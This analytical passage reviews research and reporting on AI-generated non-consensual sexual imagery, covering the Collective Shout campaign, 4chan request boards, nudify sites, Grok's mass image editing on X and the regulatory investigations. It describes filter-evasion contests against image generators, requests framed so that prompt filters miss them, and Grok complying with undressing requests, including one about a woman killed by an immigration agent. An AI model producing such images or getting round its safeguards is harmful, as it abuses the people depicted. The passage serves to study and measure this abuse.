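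Roper said eSafety mostly replied that the posts did not meet its threshold for action. An eSafety spokesperson told the news agency that the commission does not comment on specific complaints and has no power to act on abuse aimed at groups of people. That limit may explain why the commission could not deal with the campaign as a whole, but not its replies about pictures of one named woman.

Police in Western Australia told Roper they could do nothing unless she knew who the perpetrators were. The Australian Federal Police opened an investigation. Roper says it had made no progress in more than a year, though the force says it is still working on the case with state police. Place reports that the agencies did not share information, so nobody connected the accounts one person was using on different sites.

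The institute's report makes 47 recommendations. Those the news agency describes deal mainly with how abuse spreads: platforms should remove misogyny as a form of hate speech, demote posts that incite abuse and promote posts that debunk them. Collective Shout has also wanted a worldwide ban on nudify tools since 2019. The Australian government had already declined in April 2026 to define "volumetric attacks" (abuse in overwhelming numbers) in its online safety law.

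Because of the abuse, the group closed its contact forms and social media pages, and for weeks its own supporters could not reach it. Roper spent at least an hour every morning reporting and blocking accounts, until she saw a picture of herself with her face blown off and let a friend take over. She told Delaney that she began to wonder whether people in her neighbourhood recognised her. She described eight months of constant abuse, while Place writes of a year-long campaign. The group still counted 42 successful campaigns of its own in 2025, its best year.

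### Opponents who abused nobody

Many people who objected to what Collective Shout had achieved never threatened anyone. A petition with more than 260,000 signatures accused the payment companies of "interfering with legal entertainment". Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a post about it with the comment "Bravo". Place describes the petition as being against Collective Shout, but the complaint Delaney quotes is about Visa and the other payment companies.

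The International Game Developers Association said shops were removing developers' games without clear criteria or a way to appeal, sometimes after approving them, GamesRadar+ reported. The association said vague rules hit games with consensual adult content, including queer and romantic stories, because the shops were afraid of their payment providers. *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games*, a petition by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called the affair financial censorship. 404 Media asked the organisations that co-signed the open letter whether they had tried to verify its accusations, and got no reply.

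The Online Hate Prevention Institute attributes much of the anger to the false claim that Collective Shout wanted to censor all adult content. The group asked for less than that in its letter, and says it neither chose the games nor took part in the shops' discussions. But itch.io hid every game tagged as adult, without notice, and only published rules about rape, incest and underage themes several days later. Developers of lawful romance games who lost sales that week had a real grievance, whether or not they believed the false claim.

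Critics and abusers of Collective Shout were angry about the same event, in the same weeks and often on the same site. Researchers who infer coordination from bursts of similar posts would find it hard to separate them when measuring the campaign, and a platform that throttled every surge of posts about Collective Shout would have silenced the critics too. Tankard Reist distinguished critics from abusers by their conduct and told Place that the group does not mind people disagreeing with it.

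### Taylor Swift and a contest to beat filters

The people who made sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024 seem to have done it largely for fun, whereas the people who attacked Collective Shout wanted to punish their targets. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced some of the pictures to a 4chan thread where users competed to get sexual images of famous women past the filters of commercial image generators. Members of a Telegram group were making similar pictures, partly with Microsoft Designer, a hosted model.

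The images then reached X, where one post drew about 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before the site acted on it. Nearly all of that reach came from people viewing and sharing the post, so generating many more images would have added little.

Face-swap software could already produce convincing fakes of a star with years of concert footage, but generative models made the work quick enough to turn into a game. Refusals made the game interesting by giving people an obstacle to overcome, which is awkward for developers. Filters probably still put off most people who try once, but in a group that swaps tips, only one member has to succeed for everyone else to copy the picture.

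Microsoft afterwards tightened Designer's filters, and X took down posts and blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days. The search block also hid news and ordinary fan posts, but it cut off the easiest route to the pictures. Fans meanwhile flooded the site with harmless photos of her to bury the fakes. Roper had no such group of fans to help her, and when she reported a sexual fake of herself the following year, X found no violation. The White House also commented on Swift's case, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary target can expect.

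### #DignifAI and pictures with more clothes

In February 2024, 4chan users started a campaign called #DignifAI. They took photos that women had posted of themselves and used AI to lengthen skirts, raise necklines and, often, remove tattoos. Some versions added children. The pictures spread to X, where right-wing accounts with large followings shared them as improvements on the originals. The message to the women was that they should be ashamed of how they looked and lived.

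Participants in #DignifAI shared a name, a hashtag and a standard way of altering pictures, which is good evidence of coordination. But they could choose any woman whose photos were public, so #DignifAI was closer to a format for harassment than to a campaign against one person. The harassment might range from one edited picture of a woman with a few hundred followers to a pile-on against a well-known influencer.

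A skilled user of a photo editor could have made any of these pictures ten years earlier, but painting a believable dress over a bikini is slow work, and few people would have done it to a stranger's photo just to make a point. A model that redraws a marked region of a picture takes about a minute, so a crowd can take part instead of watching one skilled member. This is fairly good evidence that the model increased participation, although nobody recorded how many people took part or what they had been doing before.

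Nudity filters look for exposed skin, and the altered picture shows less of it than the original, so both an image generator and a social network would let it through. Laws and rules on intimate imagery do not fit either. A model could refuse to alter any photo of a real person without that person's consent, but it would also turn away people who want to see themselves in a different coat. The picture is abusive mostly because of its caption and because strangers are passing it around, and only the platform can see those things.

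### Fakes that follow the news

On 7 January 2026 a US immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old poet and mother of three. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremism, X users then asked Grok for degrading images of her. Grok complied with one user's request to undress her and put her in a bikini, and the user celebrated publicly. The group describes this as the latest of several waves of misogynistic abuse against Good after her death.

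Grok was producing sexualised images of women in very large numbers that month, and users could request them by replying to someone's post. The picture then appeared in the same thread, so generating it also published it. Someone could have made the image with an older photo editor, but they would have had to find a photo, edit it and post it while the news was still fresh. Speed probably mattered more in this case than in the others. It is less clear whether this was a campaign, because many strangers with the same tool could have reacted to the shooting with similar requests without coordinating.

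It is also unclear whether the sexual fakes of Olympic athletes were coordinated. International Business Times UK's *Olympic Stars Eileen Gu and Mikaela Shiffrin Targeted by Deepfake Porn* (2026) covers fakes of two skiers who competed at the Winter Olympics that February, and fake athlete accounts that link to OnlyFans, a site where subscribers pay for often sexual content. Volleyball players at the University of British Columbia were also among the women affected. No thread or call to action is known, so the fakes of Gu and Shiffrin could be the work of fans, trolls and people hoping to make money, each acting alone.

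Gu and Shiffrin have appeared in so many broadcasts that older software could have copied their faces. A university player may have little more than a team portrait and some match photos online, so a convincing fake of one is more likely to have come from a current model. If fakes of student athletes are becoming common, that would be better evidence of uplift than even a large number of fakes of champion skiers.

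### Kylie Brewer and the account in her name

Kylie Brewer makes videos about feminism and history and was used to hostile comments. In early January 2026, strangers began asking her whether a new OnlyFans account was hers. Somebody had set it up in her name and filled it with Grok-generated nude images of her. She said it was the most dejected she had ever felt.

Impostors could always copy a target's ordinary photos, but they could not easily get nude ones, which an account on a site like OnlyFans needs if anyone is to believe in it or pay for it. Here, the impostor used generated images instead. People who found the account had some reason to think Brewer had published the pictures herself, whereas a fake posted by an obvious enemy comes with a hint that it is fake.

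One person could have run the scheme, and the messages that alerted Brewer came from people who were confused or trying to help. The case is therefore weak evidence about coordinated campaigns, though it is good evidence of how a fake can add something that an older form of abuse lacked.

### How far single cases can carry an argument

Case reports are most useful for showing how an attack worked and in what order events happened. In the Collective Shout case, the shops removed the games, people became angry and called for attacks, and then the fake images appeared. The images therefore did not start the campaign, though they may have prolonged it. Case reports are also the only source for some kinds of harm. For example, a count of posts would not have shown that Roper was disturbed by a dress.

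Case reports cannot show how common these campaigns are. A case reaches the newspapers when the target is famous, when the pictures are shocking, or when the victims are experienced campaigners who keep records and know journalists. Roper and Tankard Reist are campaigners of this kind, and even they gave up reporting the abuse. A teenager or a local councillor in the same position might leave no public record. Case reports also omit campaigns that fail, as many of the 4chan calls for Zoombombing did, because journalists rarely write about them.

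Nearly everything published about the abuse of Collective Shout comes from the women themselves and the institute that helped them, so the articles about it are not independent confirmations. Some gamers claimed the women had invented the abuse, but there is little reason to doubt that it happened, because the women's and the institute's accounts agree with one another and with the posts that journalists saw. This agreement is much weaker evidence of how many people took part or how much of the material was AI-generated.

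A single case also cannot show what the same attackers would have done without the models. A fair test would compare two campaigns on the same platform, with similar anger and similar targets, where only one had access to image generators. The closest example is Tankard Reist's comparison with her earlier opponents, but the size of the provocation and the rules on X changed along with the tools.

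## Measurements of forums that make sexual images on request

On some forums, users publicly request fake nudes of someone, and other users make them. Few of these exchanges are reported in newspapers, but researchers can count the posts. Cui and colleagues collected the archived threads of one such board on 4chan from 27 January to 8 March 2026. In those 41 days, users wrote 80,366 posts in 3,661 threads and attached 49,874 images and videos.

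In a typical exchange, a requester uploads an ordinary photo of a woman and describes what the fake should show, or just writes "please". If the request appeals to a producer (a user who has the software and knows how to run it), the producer posts the fake as a reply in the same thread.

### Finding the fakes

Cui and colleagues could not inspect every file by eye, so they passed the images through four programs:

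1. A filter removed images without sexual content, such as memes and the photos that requesters had uploaded.
2. A commercial detector judged whether each remaining image was AI-generated. It flagged 13,539.
3. A detector that the researchers had trained themselves rechecked the rest for real photos in which AI had replaced only the clothes. It flagged another 2,363.
4. Google's Gemini model judged whether the person in each fake was a celebrity. It looked at the face alone and then checked its answer against the whole picture.

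The researchers did not apply the first three steps to the 8,203 videos. They inspected 200 and found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 as synthetic NCII. This brought the total to 24,105 items, 34% of them videos. Three quarters of the videos lasted between five and eight seconds.

Counting every video was a reasonable shortcut. If 2% of the videos did not belong in the count, that would be about 164 clips, too few to change any of the main results. The shortcut may slightly inflate the share of video, because every video was counted while the detectors probably missed some fake images.

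The clothing detector's results are more doubtful. The researchers built it from 103 photos, each paired with an undressed version, and it correctly classified all 42 images set aside for testing. But a program could pass that test by telling clothed bodies from naked ones, whereas on the board it had to tell fake nudes from real ones. It may therefore have counted some real amateur pornography as fake. The detector supplied only a tenth of the items, so such errors can't have distorted the total much.

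None of the four programs checks whether the person in a picture exists. A sexual image of an invented woman would count as synthetic NCII and, since Gemini would not recognise her, as an image of a private person. This is probably uncommon on a board where people mostly upload photos of real women, but there is no estimate of how often it happened.

### Have the targets changed?

By this method, 55.8% of all items and 60.3% of the videos showed people who were not celebrities. In their abstract, Cui and colleagues compare the 55.8% with "only 4.7% in prior studies" and conclude that nudification has moved from public figures to people in the users' own social circles.

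They do not say where the 4.7% comes from. The most likely source is *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* by Han, Li and colleagues (2024), who studied what was then the largest open site for sexual deepfakes. They looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in its videos in late 2023 and found that 95.3% were women. The 4.7% in the abstract may therefore be the share of targets who were not women. This would be an easy mistake to make, because Han and colleagues also describe the 95.3% in their introduction as women who were actors and musicians.

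The paper classes 271 of the 1,942 targets, or 14%, as little known. They fell far below the site's threshold for a celebrity, which was 100,000 followers on most social networks. They included 38 Guatemalan newscasters, whom two users had put into more than 300 videos.

Even 14% is a poor baseline, because the rise from 14% to 55.8% combines a change over time with a change of forum. MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025, had a celebrity-only rule, however loosely its moderators enforced it, while the 4chan board has no such rule.

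The people targeted in requests can differ greatly between 4chan boards. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected 282,154 posts from a recurring thread on one board between June and November 2025. Their program labelled 6,098 posts as requests for images of celebrities and only 190 as requests for images of private people. On the different board that Cui and colleagues studied a few months later, three quarters of requests were for images of private people.

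| Study | Where and when | What it counted | Private or little-known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MrDeepFakes, late 2023 | 1,942 most-depicted people | 14% |
| Medeiros and colleagues | One 4chan thread series, June–November 2025 | 6,288 requests with a labelled target | 3% |
| Cui and colleagues | Another 4chan board, January–March 2026 | 16,876 requests | 75% |
| Cui and colleagues | The same board and weeks | 24,105 images and videos | 56% |

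Part of the gap between the two 4chan studies comes from method. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, for ethical reasons, and a photo of an unnamed woman with the words "her please" gives a program very little text to classify. They counted 17,702 image requests in total, so most have neither label. Still, a difference this large suggests that the two boards attract people who want different things.

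The celebrity labels add their own uncertainty. On 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini was right 88 times. How much the other 12% matters depends on which way the errors run. Suppose p is the true share of private people, and Gemini misjudges celebrities and private people equally often. The measured share is then

0.88p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.558

which gives p = 0.576, so hardly anything changes. If all the errors were celebrities whom Gemini failed to recognise, the true share would be about 44%. If they all ran the other way, it would be about 68%.

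The instructions to Gemini made it more likely to overcount private people. It had to answer "Unknown" unless it was very confident, and to treat messy backgrounds and uneven lighting as signs of an ordinary person. Gemini could easily misclassify a minor influencer who takes selfies in her bedroom as a private person. However, the sampled weeks included the Winter Olympics, when interest in athletes probably raised the celebrity share.

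Two other choices probably make the figure too low. Cui and colleagues treated an influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, a much lower threshold than the one on MrDeepFakes. They also counted items rather than people. The 2,700 celebrities in their data appeared about four times on average, and private people probably appeared less often, so they would make up a larger share of individuals than of pictures. The request figure is the most robust, since even a 12-point error would leave private people with a clear majority.

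The label "private" also covers people the requester doesn't know, so a stranger's holiday photo from Instagram would get the same label as a photo of a colleague. Some requesters plainly did know the woman, but nobody has counted how many.

The best evidence for a real shift toward targeting private individuals comes from changes in how the fakes are made. Guides on MrDeepFakes advised producers to gather between 3,000 and 15,000 images of a face, which is realistic for an actor but not for a neighbour. LoRAs cut that to about 20, and current editing and video models need only one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of specific people, nearly all of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Most depicted celebrities, but one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

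The pictures on the 4chan board fit this account. The image model SDXL, for which many celebrity LoRAs exist, produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18% of those of private people. Private people also appeared more often in videos, which users can make from one photo without training anything. Han and colleagues paraphrase a community leader on MrDeepFakes who had already said that newer tools let sellers make fakes of people other than celebrities. So private people have very probably become more common targets. The size of the increase is unknown because nobody measured this board before the models arrived.

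Most targets are still women. Of the 2,083 models of specific people that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely, 96% depicted women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for models or images of real women, and 31 for those of men, on a board where Civitai users offered to pay for custom work.

### Requesters, producers and teachers

Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, examined how these users talk to one another. Oehmig, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online harm, used keywords such as "nudify" and "deepfake" to collect 7,616 posts that 4chan users wrote between December 2025 and early March 2026. Of these, 2,927 (38%) contained at least one term linked to a direct request, often a command such as "make her" or "clothes off". Because the posts were selected by keyword, the 38%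 applies to this sample and not to 4chan as a whole.

Requesters order the woman about but flatter the producer. They call producers "wizards" (the short form "wiz" appeared 777 times) and address them as "Boss" or "Master". Some offer "praise and adoration" for a picture. Most producers on the board aren't paid for requests, so admiration is probably a large part of their reward. A few earn money indirectly. Cui and colleagues found producers who put contact details in their usernames and used their free work to advertise paid commissions on private apps.

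Producers can choose which requests to answer because demand far exceeds supply. Cui and colleagues looked for the face from each request among the fakes in the same thread and found a match for 22.6% of requests. The true share answered is probably somewhat higher, since the method misses fakes in which the face is turned away or unclear.

Six of the ten most productive named accounts ran threads with their own rules. Some accepted only requests for images of private people, while others wanted women of a certain ethnicity, age or build. One promised a better chance of getting an image to requesters who gave the woman's name and explained how they knew her.

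These rules also affect the statistics. The five busiest request threads all belonged to prolific producers, and requests peaked when the most productive one opened a new thread. In a sample of only 41 days, a few producers who refuse requests for images of celebrities could noticeably raise the share of requests that target private people, even if demand stayed the same.

Cui and colleagues argue that a small core of producers sustains the board. They identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five fakes. Together these accounts posted 4,981 fakes, or 21% of the total, and the most productive posted 780. However, names are optional on 4chan, and 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the other 79% of the fakes could have come from thousands of occasional producers or from a few dozen people who left the name field blank. Uploads to Civitai, where accounts have names,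 were also concentrated. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while half of the uploaders had shared just one.

Medeiros and colleagues describe a wider cast. Besides requesters and producers, they identify:

- educators, who share guides and answer technical questions
- socialisers, who chat, repost and react
- promoters, who advertise nudify tools
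- veterans, who know the community's history and often point others to private channels

Educators wrote only 1.3% of the posts on the 4chan thread, but Medeiros and colleagues think they matter more than that share suggests. Of 71 named users who took up making fakes during the study, 40 had dealt with an educator beforehand. The researchers conclude that stopping the teaching may deter more abuse than removing the pictures. The 40 cases are weak support for this, because someone who has already decided to learn will naturally ask for help. A fair test would also need to count the users who talked to an educator and never made anything.

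Requests for pictures were answered much less often on this thread than on the board that Cui and colleagues studied. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests (0.4%) got an answer. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies that contained an image or a resource, which explains some of the difference. But people also seem to have used the thread to learn how to make images rather than to order them. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that let people make fakes themselves. When one user asked how to make realistic sexual images of people he knew, another told him to follow the celebrity guide with different photos, and said he had done this for every girl he knew.

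### Hiring the skill

A person who has a grudge against someone and a photo of them can now get a fake sexual image without knowing how to make one. They can find a stranger willing to make it or buy it from a website.

People were hiring strangers to make sexual deepfakes before the current models existed. In late 2023, MrDeepFakes had 830 public requests for paid videos, with an average asking price of $87.50. Half of the threads in its video sections were about solving technical problems, which helps explain why people paid. One buyer, who said the target was his partner, praised a seller for delivering within a week from just a few photos. The main change since then is that requesters can get such work for free, from one photo, on a board that allows private individuals as targets.

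Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudify websites in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. On the 19 sites that automated the work, the cheapest plans cost an average of 31 cents an image, and the lowest price was 6 cents. The twentieth site employed people to make the fakes and charged $20 each. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and nine could also place the person in a sexual scene. Ten stated somewhere on the site that users needed the consent of the person in the photo, but none checked.

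These figures are more than two years old, and prices and features have surely changed since. The researchers also uploaded no photos, because they thought it wrong to give such sites a picture of anyone, so they recorded only what the sites advertised.

Requesters on a forum have to please a producer, may never get an image, and often leave the woman's photo in a public thread. Someone who wants to act alone and quietly is better served by a nudify site, where they can pay a few cents and tell nobody. This may be one reason why the forums give an incomplete picture of who the targets are.

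The sites also reward people for finding new customers. Eight of the 20 gave selected partners between 25% and 50% of the revenue from people they referred, and five gave ordinary users free images for bringing in others. Medeiros and colleagues found the resulting referral links on six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, where two thirds of the 1,543 users who mentioned a nudify tool also posted one. One post drew 380 replies with such links. The word "consent" appeared in only one of the 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a tool.

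### Where the tools come from

Producers and nudify sites draw on some of the same sources. Hobbyists adapt open-weight models and share the add-on files, and others write guides that explain how to combine them. The finished fakes circulate through file-hosting services and chat apps.

According to the detector's best guess for each file, open-weight models made most of the fully synthetic images and most of the videos on the 4chan board. SDXL and its relatives made 42% of those images and Flux another 15%, while Wan made 67% of the videos. Cui and colleagues saw users get around the restrictions on hosted models in only a small number of cases. Grok accounted for 13% of model mentions in the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, although people may talk about a famous product more than they use it. If these figures are roughly right, stricter refusals by hosted models would affect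 only a small part of what these boards produce.

Removing the add-on files has not worked well either. The board's users shared links to 1,451 sexual add-ons and models, nearly all through one archive. Hosting sites had deleted 63% of the archived files at least once, but people could still download them from other links.

Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of models and add-ons on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that sharing had moved there from Civitai. Some posts support this, including one from a user who said that people now had to make private replacements. But the study began in June, after the ban, so it has no pre-ban level to compare with the rise.

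A change by one commercial tool had a clearer effect. In October 2025 its operator gave itself the right to cancel users' reward credits, and Reddit posts promoting the tool soon largely stopped. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits, and some users switched to rival tools. People who promote a site in exchange for free images apparently stop once they no longer get them. This is weak evidence about the enthusiasts on 4chan, who look down on commercial tools and like making things themselves.

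A count of nudify sites may overstate how many operate independently. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold other businesses access to their models, so several sites with different names could depend on one supplier. Closing that supplier would disrupt all of them, at least until they found another.

### Supply for abusers or coordinated campaigns?

Usually one person on these boards chooses the woman, one stranger makes the picture, and users move on to somebody else, so most of the activity is not a coordinated campaign. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, whereas fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads. Users do cooperate closely, with shared jargon, house rules and guides, but their aim is to produce pictures of many different women.

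Requesters' motives are also mixed. Han and colleagues read 263 of the paid requests on MrDeepFakes and found that 24% explicitly mentioned the buyer's own sexual pleasure. Some buyers wanted to humble or punish the woman. On 4chan, Oehmig found a man asking for fakes of a woman and her daughter to get back at the woman's husband. Neither study counted how many requesters meant to send the picture to the target or to anyone she knew. Many may have wanted it only for themselves, in which case the woman might never find out. Such private use is still abuse, but it is not harassment in the way a raid or a pile-on is.

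The boards can nevertheless supply images to a campaign organised elsewhere. A group already attacking a woman can get a sexual fake of her even if none of its members can make one, and the producer need not know or care what it is for. Producers who demand names make such a campaign easier, because once a thread contains a woman's photo, her name, her connection to the requester and a fake nude, any reader has most of what they need to find her and send the picture to her family or employer.

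Much of what happens after a request is posted is hidden from researchers. In Oehmig's sample, 318 posts mentioned the messaging app Kik and 271 mentioned Discord. In Medeiros and colleagues' thread, some veteran users said they kept their more extreme pictures for private groups, partly because they believed American law did not reach them there. If a requester shared a finished fake in a school group chat and thirty classmates passed it on, the 4chan data would show only one answered request.

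## Measurements of Grok, an image generator built into a social network

From late December 2025, X users could ask Grok for a fake nude by replying to a photo of the person, whereas on a 4chan board they would have to persuade a stranger to make it. The requests and results were public, so researchers could sample them. One estimate covers the eleven days before X first restricted the feature, and a more detailed study covers five weeks after the restrictions.

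### From the edit button to the restrictions

The surge in sexualized images began on 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Two days later Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), she thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would not comply.

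Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer, xAI, was doing. Governments reacted at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating both X and the users who spread the pictures, and that a Brazilian lawmaker, Erika Hilton, had reported X and Grok to federal prosecutors. Malaysia and the Philippines also temporarily blocked Grok.

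On 9 January, X then limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reported that Grok would no longer generate sexualised images in public posts on X, and that X would add further limits where such images are illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks, while nine Reuters reporters began testing the new limits on photos of themselves.

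Some of the material stayed online for months. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, the chatbot's separate website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly. SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

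### Two investigations without a decision

Neither of the two main European investigations had produced a decision on Grok by early December 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, X must assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. In February Ofcom determined that xAI, which built the model, fell outside its powers in this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so the case concerns X as the platform where the pictures appeared.

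Ofcom also tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. The case page, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), contains no results from those tests. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X, and X had fixed the fault. But Ofcom said this was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the investigation.

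Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence and give X a chance to respond. It planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to stop doing business with X, or internet providers to block it.

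The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report first. An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

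Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X, concludes that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. X could argue that Grok is a separate service that did not belong in the reports. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, it could find a breach without establishing how many abusive images Grok made.

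In a commentary dated 3 December, Vergnolle treats the outcome of the case as still open. The EU accepted corrective measures from X in July, but according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), they relate to a €120 million fine from December 2025, before the Grok episode. A separate EU ban on AI nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), too late to cover the pictures from January.

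X announced both restrictions before the Commission opened its case, and the second two days after Ofcom opened its own. Public outrage and national blocks therefore seem to have changed Grok much faster than formal proceedings did, although X may have acted partly because it expected them.

### Three million images in eleven days

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X from 29 December to 8 January. That is an average of about 190 a minute over the 11 days. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. An AI program classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, and the researchers applied that share to the full total.

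Because the sample was so large, another random sample would probably have changed the total by no more than about 30,000 either way. The program's mistakes could have changed it more. Its F1 score, a measure lowered by both false alarms and missed images, was 95%. If false alarms and misses were equally common, they would cancel out. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if all were misses.

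The definition affects what the figure means more than any of these errors do. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. The researchers had neither the prompts nor the original photos, so they could not tell whether the person had agreed to the picture or was already wearing a bikini in the original. A photorealistic image of an invented person in swimwear would count the same as the edited photo of Yukari.

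The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, an unknown share of which were synthetic NCII. This qualification is often omitted. Even *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the estimate as covering images of real people.

The estimate for children was misreported in the same way. The researchers found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children and scaled this up to a total of about 23,000. Because there were so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which turns a central estimate into a minimum. Vergnolle also treats every sexualised image, a category that includes swimwear, as meeting a legal definition that the researchers did not apply.

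The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The 65% figure is higher partly because it includes images of men and children, and probably also because the Times used a stricter threshold. Even the lower estimate is about 75 times the 24,105 fakes that Cui and colleagues counted in 41 days on the 4chan board they studied, although the board's images were generally more explicit.

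### A sample from after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues of Delft University of Technology asked X for data in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act's provision for researchers. After X declined, they set up ten accounts solely to collect data, which they admit probably broke X's rules. At random times each day, the accounts opened the page that lists Grok's latest public replies and saved the roughly twenty conversations on it.

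Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 the team gathered 2,039,067 conversations this way. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041. The researchers then narrowed these down in two steps:

1. Qwen3.5, a model that can read both text and images, checked whether the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It answered yes to both questions for 2,643 conversations.
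2. One researcher looked at each of the 2,643 and confirmed 1,526. The team used a single checker so that fewer people would have to see the material.

The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of these cases, the user wrote as though the photo showed themselves, so the person pictured may have consented. Excluding them leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only this doubt about consent and is not a margin of error.

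The real uncertainty is considerably larger, because some of the 1,436 conversations with missing images probably lost them when a user or X deleted something abusive. If all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would rise to 5.8%, though this is very unlikely.

Qwen3.5 may also have missed more cases than its test results suggest. Three researchers checked its answers on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and found that it had caught more than 98% of the real cases. That seems to mean it missed about one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. The full dataset had more than 47,000 unflagged conversations, so the same rate would mean about 470 missed cases, enough to raise the share from 3% to about 4%. A single miss is too little to base an estimate on, but 3% is probably too low.

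The cases were spread over time rather than concentrated in one week. On most days, they made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, though their share once rose slightly above 6%. All of them were in public posts, where X had said in January that Grok would no longer generate sexualised images.

### What users asked Grok to change

Fontana and colleagues used a language model to sort summaries of the 1,526 cases into eleven kinds of edit. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because three quarters of the cases involved at least two kinds.

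| Change requested | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothes or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or adding nudity | 42.2% |
| One particular costume, such as a maid or a bunny | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| Different or transparent material | 14.7% |
| Larger or reshaped body parts | 10.3% |
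| Shorter hems, slits or cut-outs | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A changed face or expression | 5.1% |

Many of these requests would look innocent on their own, because people have all sorts of reasons to ask an image editor to change a dress or turn a figure around. Some users attached a photo of the target and a photo of a costume and asked Grok to combine them, so the text revealed little. A filter that searches prompts for sexual words would miss such a request, and one that looks only for nudity would miss many of the finished pictures. Fontana and colleagues argue that X should check the photos, the request, the earlier conversation and the result together before Grok posts anything.

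Swimwear is surprisingly rare in the table, given how often the reports from January mentioned bikinis. X's new measures may have blocked requests for bikinis fairly well, and users may then have asked for other outfits, which would be displacement within a single tool. However, there is no similar breakdown of requests from early January, so bikinis may never have been as common as the news coverage suggested.

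### Who the targets were

Of the confirmed cases, 85.9% involved one target and 11.6% involved two. Qwen3.5 classified 80.9% of all targets as feminine in appearance and 19.1% as masculine. The model's labels matched the researchers' own 96% of the time for the number of targets and 99.5% for apparent gender.

The share of men among targets is well above the 4% or so on MrDeepFakes and among the Civitai models of real people. One reason may be that people on X also use sexualised pictures for ridicule. Donald Trump was the third most common named target, with 20 cases, and one user asked for a picture of him in a gothic bunny costume. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

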